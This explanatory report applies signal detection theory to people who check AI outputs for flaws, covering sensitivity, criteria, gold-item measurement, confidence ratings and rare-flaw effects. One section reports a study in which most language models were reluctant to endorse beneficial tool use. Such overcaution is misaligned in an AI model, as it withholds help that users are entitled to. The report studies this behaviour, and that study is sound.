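# Signal detection theory as a model of human labelers who look for flaws in AI outputs

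## What does signal detection theory say about a person checking AI outputs?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people decide, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint lights and tones, and others have since applied it to radiologists who read mammograms and airport staff who look for weapons in suitcases. The model explains a person's mistakes by two quantities: sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell cases where the thing is present from cases where it is absent, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting that it is present. People with equal sensitivity, including those who check AI outputs, can make very different mistakes because their criteria differ.

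Companies that build AI systems pay people called labelers to judge the systems' outputs. A labeler may mark factual errors in an answer, look for bugs in a program or say which of two replies is better. Developers use some of these judgments to evaluate a model and others to train it. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the labels to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs roughly as the labelers would. The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model scores far more outputs than people could read, so flaws that labelers tend to overlook can spread well beyond the outputs they saw.

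Other labelers watch over systems already in use. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) describes the overseer's job as detecting malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions, and then intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a senior radiologist who audits a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In both training and oversight, the labeler looks for flaws. A flaw is any property of an output that the labeler is supposed to report, and an output without one is called sound.

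### From evidence to a flag

*Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, introduces the model with the example of someone on a foggy night who hears what might be footsteps and half sees what might be a figure. The brain combines these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. A labeler reading an AI-written summary of a medical article is in much the same position. The labeler might notice a date that looks wrong, an unfamiliar citation, and a conclusion that comes a little too quickly, which together give some amount of evidence that the summary has a flaw.

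That quantity is noisy. A sound summary can look suspicious because the article was odd, and a wrong one can be well written. The labeler also varies, and may find the same paragraph more doubtful in the morning than late in the afternoon. Over many outputs, the evidence from sound ones forms a bell curve, and the evidence from flawed ones forms another, centered further to the right. The standard version of the model assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Because they overlap, the labeler will make some mistakes wherever they set the cutoff for calling an output flawed.

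The labeler draws a line all the same, and flags every output whose evidence lies above it. Four things can happen:

| | Labeler flags it | Labeler passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Hit | Miss |
| Sound output | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm in this model is not a guess. The sound output really did look bad enough to the labeler on that occasion.

Two proportions describe the whole table: the hit rate H, which is the share of flawed outputs that the labeler flags, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of sound outputs that the labeler flags. The miss rate is just 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA. From H and FA come the two quantities of the theory:

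d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from its middle. Thus z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two bell curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the labeler might as well toss a coin. The criterion c is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0 the labeler misses flaws and flags sound outputs at equal rates. A positive c means reluctance to flag, and a negative c means eagerness. (How many judged outputs it takes to estimate either number well is a separate matter, and a troublesome one.)

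If sensitivity stays at d′ = 2, the hit and false-alarm rates depend on the criterion. A labeler who flags very readily, with c = −1, catches 98% of flaws but also flags half of all sound outputs. At c = 0, the labeler catches 84% of flaws and flags 16% of sound outputs, and at c = 1 these rates fall to 50% and 2%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a labeler who cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones, the curve is a straight diagonal on which the two rates are equal. Greater sensitivity bends it toward the corner where the labeler catches every flaw and flags no sound outputs. Changing only the criterion moves the labeler along the same curve, so catching more flaws also means raising more false alarms. To reach a better curve, the labeler needs better evidence, which can come from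 more knowledge, more time or better tools.

Papers differ over what counts as the signal. In this report, the signal is the flaw. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal for measuring people who judge debates between AI systems, instead counts a hit when the judge recognizes a true claim. Swapping the signal leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A judge with a criterion of −0.5 for accepting truths has a criterion of +0.5 for flagging falsehoods, so a reader who misses the switch will mistake a credulous judge for a harsh one.

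### Two labelers with the same sensitivity

Suppose two labelers each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The share of flawed outputs, here 10%, is the base rate.

| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .84 | .50 |
| False-alarm rate | .16 | .02 |
| Flaws caught | 84 | 50 |
| Flaws missed | 16 | 50 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 144 | 18 |
| Sound outputs passed | 756 | 882 |
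| Correct judgments | 840 | 932 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| c | 0 | 1.03 |

B labels 93.2% of outputs correctly and A labels 84%, yet the two are almost equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. B requires more evidence before flagging an output and therefore misses half the flaws, which defeats the purpose of checking. This reluctance to flag still raises B's percent correct, because sound outputs are nine times as common as flawed ones. A third labeler who passed every output without reading it would be right 900 times, or 90% of the time, and would also score higher than A.

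The ranking also depends on how many of the outputs are flawed. If 500 of the 1,000 were flawed and both labelers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, A would still be right 840 times and B only 740.

The share of flaws that people catch doesn't by itself measure how well they detect flaws, since a labeler who flags everything catches them all. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), for example, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Afterwards, 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. The direct question may have helped participants recall real observations, or it may only have made them readier to report a fault. These explanations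 can't be separated without the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of people who would report a decline in a system that stayed reliable, and that rate is unknown because every participant worked with a failing system.

The criterion can also move while overall accuracy stays much the same. In a web experiment, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's recommendation, with or without further material, or explored the evidence with the AI's help but without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but in all three groups that saw recommendations the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people working alone. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this shift. Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias, which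 may be too strong a term. Their fitted baseline was 1.16, and if that is a fair guide to the people who worked alone, recommendations made people who were very reluctant to say the theme was present somewhat less reluctant, which might be an improvement. Participants were also looking for a theme in a word puzzle, not a flaw in an AI's output.

All of this assumes that evidence comes in degrees, which one could reasonably doubt for some flaws. If a date is wrong, for example, the labeler either knows the right one or doesn't. On an all-or-none model, the labeler detects a certain share of flaws outright and guesses about the rest, and every false alarm is a guess. The share detected is then (H − FA)/(1 − FA), which is 81% for labeler A and 49% for labeler B. A is therefore far better on this model, although the two had equal skill on the graded model with the same data. Every way of scoring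 the two labelers, including percent correct, assumes some model of how they detect flaws.

The usual argument for treating evidence as graded is that people can say how sure they are, and their surer judgments tend to be right more often. The evidence is probably graded in most checking of AI outputs, where a labeler weighs tone, plausibility and half-remembered facts. This is less clear when an output's only flaw is one wrong date. Two bell curves will also describe a batch badly if most outputs are plainly fine, some are plainly broken and a few are hard to call. A single d′ will then depend a good deal on how many easy cases the batch contains.

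### Where the criterion should sit

Whether Labeler B's reluctance to flag flaws is negligent depends on the consequences of missed flaws and false alarms. The theory's formula for the best criterion requires only those consequences and the base rate of flaws.

Start from a single output. The labeler has some amount of evidence and can ask how many times likelier that amount is from a flawed output than from a sound one. This is the likelihood ratio. It equals 1 at the midpoint between the two curves and rises to the right. To maximize the expected payoff, Landy shows, the labeler should flag whenever the ratio reaches a value β*. In terms of flaws, with p for the base rate and all costs written as positive numbers:

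β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The first bracket is the odds, before looking, that an output is sound. The second compares what is at stake when the output is sound with what is at stake when it is flawed. To turn β* into a position on the evidence scale, one uses a convenient property of equal normal curves: at a distance x from the midpoint, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times x. Hence

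c* = ln β*/d′

Landy measures the criterion from the center of the no-signal curve, so the formula has an extra d′/2, but the line falls in the same place.

In the example, d′ is 2, the base rate is 10% and both kinds of error are equally bad, so β* is 9, its logarithm is about 2.2, and c* is about 1.1. A labeler who uses this criterion judges about 930 of 1,000 outputs correctly, the most possible with that sensitivity, but misses about 54% of the flaws. Labeler B's criterion of 1.03 is very close to this optimum for accuracy.

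A checker who uses the evidence perfectly still lets more than half the flaws through, because flaws are rare. The average flawed output lies one standard deviation above the midpoint, where the evidence is about 7.4 times more likely to come from a flawed output than from a sound one. But sound outputs outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so the chance that this output is flawed is only 45%, and a checker who wants to be right as often as possible should pass it.

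But hardly anyone employs labelers to maximize accuracy. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and correct judgments bring no extra reward, the difference in harm exactly offsets the base rate, so β* is 1, c* is 0, and labeler A has the ideal criterion. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, A's 16 misses and 144 false alarms total 288, and B's 50 misses and 18 false alarms total 468. A's errors do less harm than B's whenever a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

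Under the same rule, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a labeler should flag any output that is more likely than not to be flawed. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the labeler should flag any output with more than a 10% chance of a flaw. An instruction such as "flag only clear errors" therefore implies a judgment about how bad misses are relative to false alarms, whether or not its writer considered the question.

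The best criterion also depends on sensitivity, and when flaws are rare, it is stricter for weaker labelers. If the base rate stays at 10% and the stakes stay equal, but d′ falls to 1, the criterion that maximizes accuracy rises to 2.2. A labeler who adopts it misses about 96% of flaws and judges about 901 of 1,000 outputs correctly, one more than by flagging nothing. At d′ = 3, the best criterion is 0.73 and the miss rate is 22%. So a developer who rewards labelers for accuracy on mostly sound outputs gives the least able ones good reason to flag almost nothing.

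Landy's baggage screeners and radiologists face the same kind of conflict. Weapons and tumors are rare, which favors a high criterion, but missing one can be disastrous, which favors a low one. The formula gives the right balance for an ideal observer who knows the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is. Landy notes that people set their criteria much less well than this when their target is rare. Labelers of AI outputs have a further difficulty, because nobody knows how often a new model errs until someone has checked its work.

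### Origins, and the step to AI oversight

The idea of measuring sensations by the errors people make goes back to Gustav Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). People who lift two slightly different weights sometimes say the lighter one is heavier. Fechner attributed this to random variation in the feeling of heaviness, and realized that how often people make the mistake shows how far apart the two feelings are, in units of that variation. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the method to qualities with no physical scale, such as how much people prefer one thing to another.

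Many RLHF labelers choose the better of two outputs, a task close to Thurstone's set-up. They need no criterion for flagging, because they just pick whichever output looks less flawed. If d′ = 2 and each pair has one flawed and one sound output, the model predicts that labelers will choose correctly about 92% of the time. The drawback is that they never have to say whether even the better output is good enough.

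The yes-or-no version of the theory grew out of statistical decision theory and work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. In 1954 Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox set out the mathematics of detecting signals, and Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. David Green and Swets gave the theory its standard form in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. They objected that older methods could not separate what an observer could sense from how willing the observer was to say yes.

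Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the main case for applying signal detection theory to human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that laws and guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces risk, and that this requires overseers who reliably detect errors. They propose signal detection theory as a framework for studying what helps or hinders overseers. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can detect errors. Response bias, their term for what the criterion measures, is the overseer's tendency to report an error given the evidence perceived. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Training people to recognize errors will do little if they already see the errors but don't report them. If they can't see the errors, urging them to speak up will mostly add false alarms.

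Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones. Including unfairness is the more ambitious part of their proposal, because someone must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair, whereas inaccuracy can normally be checked against a fact. Suppose a hiring program recommends far fewer women than men for a job. An overseer who flags the program scores a hit if fairness means equal rates of recommendation. The same flag may be a false alarm if fairness means equal treatment of equally qualified applicants and the applicants differed in qualifications. An overseer who consistently applies one standard will appear to have poor sensitivity when an auditor scores the work by another, and training in vigilance would not help. A low d′ for unfairness might therefore mean that overseers cannot detect it, or that they and the auditor define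 it differently.

There is some evidence that the theory works for judgments of this sort, though not yet with AI outputs. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a series of studies of how people perceive discrimination, the extent of the harm had a small effect on sensitivity (people's ability to tell discriminatory outcomes from others) and a large effect on response bias (how readily they called an outcome discriminatory). Research on inaccurate outputs is closer to the overseer's work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that use the theory to study how the design of information affects people who check what an AI has extracted.

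Gaube and colleagues have since built the idea into a general framework for oversight, in which overseers gather evidence from cues until they have enough to justify stepping in. This can fail at three points. The cues may be unavailable, for instance because the system logs nothing useful, or the overseer may fail to notice them, or may notice them but misjudge what they mean. Missing and unnoticed cues both lower sensitivity. Misjudgment is harder to classify, because Gaube and colleagues say that interpretation depends partly on prior beliefs and the perceived costs of errors, which are also the terms in the formula for the best criterion. An overseer who reads the cues correctly but believes the system almost never fails will still let many flaws pass.

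Detecting flaws is also only part of an overseer's job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that an effective overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions. Sensitivity falls under knowledge. The criterion depends partly on intentions, because an overseer who mainly wants to avoid trouble with a manager will weigh false alarms differently from one who mainly wants to protect patients. The theory does not cover the power to act. A radiologist may flag every faulty reading and still protect no one if the hospital ignores the flags.

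## How are a labeler's sensitivity and criterion measured?

Counting a labeler's hits and false alarms requires knowing which outputs are flawed, and in ordinary labeling nobody knows this. The usual solution is to mix in gold items, which are outputs whose correct label is known because experts checked them or someone deliberately inserted a flaw, such as a bug in a program. Labelers shouldn't be able to tell gold items from the rest, or they may check them more carefully. The gold items need to include sound outputs as well as flawed ones, because d′ and c both require a false-alarm rate.

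The labeler's hit and false-alarm rates on the gold items go into the formulas for d′ and c. But the formulas fail when a labeler catches every flaw or never flags a sound output, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This often happens with small sets of gold items and rarely means the labeler is perfect.

One common correction changes only rates of 0, which become 1/(2N), and rates of 1, which become 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. The log-linear correction instead adds 0.5 to all four cells of every labeler's table, so the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(flawed items + 1), and the false-alarm rate changes in the same way. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction usually came closer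 to the true d′, and its average estimate was always too low. The 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction, sometimes badly. For an observer with a d′ of 1 who said yes on 95% of the trials without a signal, the rule's average estimate was 0.56 after 100 trials and 0.95 after 400.

Any correction makes the score depend partly on the size of the test. A labeler who flags none of 20 sound items gets a log-linear false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and one who flags none of 200 gets 0.25%. If their hit rates are equal, the larger test produces a d′ 0.83 higher and a c 0.41 higher. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that the number of trials and task difficulty can also distort d′. It is safest to compare labelers on gold sets of the same size and difficulty.

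### How many flawed items are enough?

Suppose a labeler's true hit rate is .84 and true false-alarm rate is .16, which makes d′ about 2 and c about 0. The labeler gets 10 flawed and 90 sound gold items, and flags 14 of the sound ones, about as many as one would expect. The number of flaws caught will vary by luck, and the estimates, here with the log-linear correction, vary with it:

| Flaws caught out of 10 | Chance of this result | Estimated d′ | Estimated c |
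|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 1.47 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 29% | 1.75 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 33% | 2.09 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 17% | 2.69 | −0.35 |

In the remaining 6% of cases, the labeler catches six or fewer. A manager who saw only the estimates might judge the same labeler mediocre one month and excellent the next.

An interval around each estimate makes this uncertainty visible. A standard approximation for the variance of d′ is

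var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/(N₁φ₁²) + FA(1 − FA)/(N₂φ₂²)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound gold items, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(FA). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, the standard error being the square root of the variance. The standard error of c is half that of d′. For the same labeler:

| Flawed + sound gold items | 95% interval for d′ | 95% interval for c |
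|---|---|---|
| 10 + 90 | 2 ± 0.98 | 0 ± 0.49 |
| 10 + 990 | 2 ± 0.94 | 0 ± 0.47 |
| 50 + 50 | 2 ± 0.59 | 0 ± 0.30 |
| 200 + 200 | 2 ± 0.30 | 0 ± 0.15 |

Adding 900 sound items to the smallest test barely reduces the uncertainty, which comes almost entirely from the ten flawed items. Even a test with 50 items of each kind can't reliably distinguish a labeler with a d′ of 2 from one with a d′ of 1.5, because the difference between two such estimates has an uncertainty of about ±0.8.

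If 2% of real outputs are flawed, a gold set with the same mix needs 5,000 items to include 100 flawed ones. A set that is half flawed needs only 200 items, but labelers may flag more readily when they see flaws more often. The test would then measure a criterion that they don't use in their normal work.

Analyzing many labelers together can give better estimates from the same gold items. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) presents software that calculates confidence intervals by the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies, and argues for multilevel models as an alternative. A multilevel model estimates all the labelers at once and pulls the noisiest individual results toward the group average.

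Adding up everyone's counts is riskier, because labelers' criteria can differ. If two labelers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other a criterion of 1, their combined hit rate is about 74% and their combined false-alarm rate about 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.3.

### Confidence ratings

A plain flag gives one point on a labeler's ROC curve. Asking how sure the labeler is gives several points from the same work. Suppose a labeler rates 100 flawed and 100 sound gold items on a four-point scale:

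| | Surely flawed | Probably flawed | Probably sound | Surely sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 63 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Sound outputs | 5 | 16 | 29 | 50 |

Each boundary between neighboring ratings acts as a criterion, so a scale with r ratings gives r − 1 points on the curve, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The analyst begins by counting only "surely flawed" as a flag, then includes "probably flawed", and finally "probably sound":

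| Lowest rating counted as a flag | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | .63 | .05 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| Probably flawed | .83 | .21 | 1.76 | −0.07 |
| Probably sound | .95 | .50 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

If the two bell curves were equally wide, every row would give the same d′, apart from chance variation. Here d′ falls as the criterion loosens. With 100 items of each kind, the drop could be chance, but if it persisted over more items, it would suggest that the evidence from flawed outputs varies more than the evidence from sound ones. That would be unsurprising, since some flaws are glaring and others barely visible. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly doubtful and point out that yes-or-no data can't test it.

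Ratings can show whether the evidence from flawed outputs varies more than the evidence from sound ones. The analyst plots z(H) against z(FA) and fits a straight line, whose slope equals the standard deviation of the evidence from sound outputs divided by that from flawed ones. In the example the slope is about 0.80, so the curve for flawed outputs is about 1.25 times as wide as the curve for sound ones. When the widths differ in this way, a labeler who only becomes stricter will seem to have become more sensitive. A company might tell its labelers to flag only clear errors, see their d′ rise, and wrongly conclude that the new instruction had made them better at detecting flaws.

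The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed output gives the labeler more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen sound one. From the fitted line,

area = Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²))

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The intercept here is about 1.63, so the area is about .90. Multiplying z(.90) by √2 puts the result back on the scale of d′, at about 1.8. The criterion needs a new reference point as well, because the midpoint between two curves of different widths has no special meaning. One option is −z(FA), the distance of the line from the center of the curve for sound outputs.

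Ratings also reduce the need for corrections. A labeler who uses the whole scale will seldom produce rates of 0 or 1 at every boundary, and Hautus suggests merging neighboring categories where a rate is still extreme. Labelers need some training to use the whole scale, since those who use only its two ends are in effect still giving yes-or-no answers.

### Choosing between two outputs

Psychologists call the RLHF labeler's choice between two outputs two-alternative forced choice. If one output is flawed and the other sound, the labeler can subtract the evidence against one from the evidence against the other. The average difference is d′. Both pieces of evidence are noisy, so the difference has twice the variance of either and a standard deviation of √2. The labeler is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/√2), and turning this around gives

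d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

A labeler who chooses correctly between two outputs 75% of the time has a d′ of about 0.95. At 60% it is 0.36, and at 90% it is 1.81. These percentages aren't comparable with accuracy on single outputs. A labeler with a d′ of 0.95 and a neutral criterion who judges outputs one at a time is right about 68% of the time when half of them are flawed.

A general readiness to flag does not affect the choice, because it makes both outputs look worse by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A preference for one position, however, changes that difference. Suppose a labeler with a d′ of 2 favors the output on the left by one unit of evidence, meaning one standard deviation of the evidence from a single output. This labeler chooses correctly 98.3% of the time when the sound output is on the left and 76% of the time when it is on the right.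 The average is 87%, which the formula converts to a d′ of 1.6.

If the sound output were always on the left, the test would give a d′ of 3. Putting it on each side equally often makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. To get the correct d′, the analyst scores the two arrangements separately and treats "left" as the yes response. The labeler chooses left 98.3% of the time when the sound output is on the left and 24% of the time when it is on the right, so d′ is [z(.983) − z(.24)]/√2, or 2.0.

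The calculation still needs pairs in which one output is known to be better. Real pairs often contain two flawed outputs, or one that is accurate but rude and one that is polite but slightly wrong. In these cases, the labeler's choice depends on what they value as well as what they notice.

### Several flaws, and disagreement about what counts

The basic model treats each output as either flawed or sound, with at most one flaw to find, but long outputs can contain several. If a labeler has a 50% chance of noticing each flaw, independently of the others, they will flag an output with three flaws 87.5% of the time. A 2% chance of a false alarm on each sentence of a sound output adds up to a 33% chance over twenty sentences. The same labeler will therefore have quite different hit and false-alarm rates for short and long answers. They may also score a hit by accident, by objecting to a correct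 citation in an answer whose real flaw is a wrong date.

Asking labelers to mark exactly where each error is exposes such accidents but creates other problems. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and their markings overlapped with an F1 score of only about 0.20 on one measure and 0.34 on another, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Different standards could explain the low overlap, but so could ordinary misses, because two people who each find a random half of the real errors will, on average, share only half of what they find. The false-alarm rate is also undefined when labelers can place marks anywhere, because the places they correctly left unmarked can't be counted. Dividing the output into fixed units, such as individual claims, makes it possible to count them.

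Disagreement over what counts as a flaw does more damage, because it looks like a difference in criterion. Consider 200 outputs, of which 50 have serious errors, 50 have only a carelessly rounded figure and 100 are clean. Labeler C doesn't count rounding as a flaw, and flags 84% of the serious errors and 16% of everything else. Labeler D does, and flags 84% of both kinds of error and 16% of the clean outputs. By their own standards, both have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. If the gold labels count rounding as a flaw, C appears to have a d′ of 1.0 and a criterion of 0.5, and so looks less sensitive and more reluctant to flag. If they don't, D appears to have a d′ of 1.3 and a criterion of −0.35, and so looks less sensitive and too ready to flag. Urging C to flag more would only produce more false alarms on clean outputs, whereas a sentence about rounding in the instructions might resolve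 the disagreement.

For some flaws, no such sentence is available. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss how regulators might check that overseers are effective. One option is to record whether overseers detect a system's problematic outputs while monitoring it for a set time. This test needs gold labels. For fairness, those labels depend on the chosen definition, as in the earlier hiring example, and Langer et al. warn that no system can satisfy all the definitions at once.

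Standards can also change during labeling. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, studied people who sort social media posts during disasters. Posts in the category "caution and advice" might at first warn of an approaching hurricane and later tell people not to drink contaminated water. They use d′ and a criterion as a basic description of labeling, but object that the theory does not account for such changes or for other problems of judging concepts. They distinguish people who have not learned the category from people who know it but apply it wrongly in the moment. Both groups can have the same d′, although more teaching would probably help only the first group.

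Gold labels are sometimes wrong, and these errors lower the measured sensitivity of the best labelers most. Suppose a labeler catches 84% of flaws and flags 2% of sound outputs, for a d′ of 3.05. If the experts missed a flaw in 5% of the gold items they marked as sound, the labeler's correct flags on those items count as false alarms. The apparent false-alarm rate rises to about 6%, and the measured d′ drops to about 2.5.

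### Flaws that come in degrees

*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) offers a way to handle unclear cases by giving each case a value s between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a signal, and a value r for how strongly the person responded. Its example is air traffic control. United States rules define a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, but controllers often act sooner. The example uses only horizontal distance and sets s at 1 for a collision, .9 at 5 miles and .5 at 10 miles.

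Each case can then belong partly to several outcomes:

- hit = the smaller of s and r
- miss = s − r, or 0 if that is negative
- false alarm = r − s, or 0 if that is negative
- correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

If a rounded figure counts as a flaw to degree s = .3 and a labeler responds with .8, the judgment is .3 of a hit, .5 of a false alarm and .2 of a correct rejection. The overall hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − s. The analyst then calculates d′ from these rates with the usual formula.

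The method also works with yes-or-no answers, but it then penalizes labelers for borderline cases, where neither answer matches s. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that a person who receives more borderline cases will look worse for that reason alone. They also acknowledge that the choice of s is partly subjective. For AI outputs, s could be the share of experts who call something a flaw.

This is fairer than classing every case as simply flawed or not flawed, but it doesn't separate labelers' standards for what counts as a flaw from their criteria. If careless rounding counts as half a flaw, labeler C's criterion is 0.35 and labeler D's is −0.23. Each is now treated as partly at fault, and they still seem to differ in how readily they flag. To learn that they actually disagree about whether careless rounding is a flaw, someone has to score the rounding cases separately or ask them.

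### Comparing criteria across different tests

The model also puts all evidence on one scale, whatever the kind of flaw. A labeler might be very good at spotting factual errors, with a d′ of 3, and poor at spotting faulty reasoning, with a d′ of 0.5. If this labeler always uses the same threshold and flags 6.7% of sound outputs, the measured criterion, c, is 0.22 on a test where 90% of the flaws are factual, 0.69 with an even mix, and 1.11 if only 10% are factual. The criterion rises although the threshold stays fixed, because c is measured from a midpoint that moves as the average flaw becomes harder to see.

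A study of language models from October 2026 takes up this problem. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, argue that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples and can't be compared across benchmarks. Their test, FLIPACT, asks a model whether using a certain tool is wise in a certain situation. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. A rule computes how much closer the tool brings the room to its normal state:

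ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is the distance of the present state from normal, δ is the direction in which the tool changes it, and μ is the size of the change. For every model, the score runs from −3 to 3, and the right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of yes answers at each score. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the score τ at which it crosses one half measures the criterion. A positive τ means reluctance to act.

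Of the 44 models, 21 that ran without a separate reasoning step had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were reluctant to act. Some of this apparent reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". To measure this, the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for "no" makes a model look reluctant under the original wording and eager under the reversed one, whereas real reluctance to act shows up in both. Of the 16 models that answered both versions, four mostly preferred "no", and the other twelve stayed reluctant.

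On the graded scale, the models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed, but hardly to how much. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so Dong and colleagues estimated τ by extending the fitted curve beyond the data. They therefore use τ only for its sign and for ranking models. τ also did not consistently predict the models' criteria on four other benchmarks. On one that tests when to call a software tool, the correlation was −0.01. A shared scale makes criteria comparable on one kind of question, but a model's criterion may differ on another kind.

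The study included no people, so its finding of widespread reluctance is not evidence about human labelers. A researcher could still adapt its design to them by seeding summaries with figures that are wrong by 1%, 5%, 20% or 100% and recording how often each labeler flags each size of error. The size that a labeler flags half the time is a threshold in units that anyone can understand, and researchers could use it to compare labelers who saw different batches. Asking some labelers "Is this flawed?" and others "Is this sound?" would reveal a general preference for saying yes. People may well respond more to the size of an error than these models did, but that would need testing, and nobody has a rule for computing the size of flaws such as misleading emphasis.

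### Scoring judges claim by claim

The forum proposal about debates between AI systems, mentioned earlier for its reversed definition of a hit, applies these measures to human judges. Experiments on debate have usually recorded only whether the judge picked the right side. Under the proposal, the judge would rate the truth of each claim, and give a confidence for each rating, before choosing a winner. Each debate would then yield many judgments from which to calculate the judge's d′.

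The confidence ratings would also be used to calculate meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their mistakes. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to show the same link between confidence and correctness. Under the proposal, a ratio of meta-d′ to actual d′ of about 0.8 is good, and one below 0.5 is poor. A judge with a high d′ and a low ratio can tell true claims from false ones but doesn't know which of their own judgments to trust. This matters if the judge's confidence determines which claims get a further check.

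The proposal reports no data, and some of its reference values are off. It equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%. The first figure is roughly right for choosing between two claims, and the second for judging claims one at a time. An unbiased labeler with a d′ of 1 who judges single claims is right about 69% of the time.

Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. If a debate has ten false claims, the estimate of d′ is uncertain by almost a full unit in either direction. Meta-d′ is even harder to estimate because it depends on how confident the judge was in each of a few mistakes. The claims in a debate also support one another, so a judge who accepts a false premise may also accept the claims that depend on it. Ten linked errors provide much less information than ten independent ones, so an uncertainty interval that assumes independence will be too narrow.

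## What happens to detection when flaws are rare?

Labelers who do well on a test full of seeded flaws may do much worse in ordinary work, where flaws are rare. The evidence comes mainly from research on visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the first well-known demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Untrained volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). In 1,000 pictures, those rates would mean 35 misses among 500 targets at 50% and 3 among 10 at 1%.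 The total number of misses would fall, but each target would be about four times as likely to be missed.

When targets were rare, people missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they were applying a stricter criterion rather than seeing less well. Later experiments found the opposite shift when targets were very common, with people missing fewer targets and raising more false alarms.

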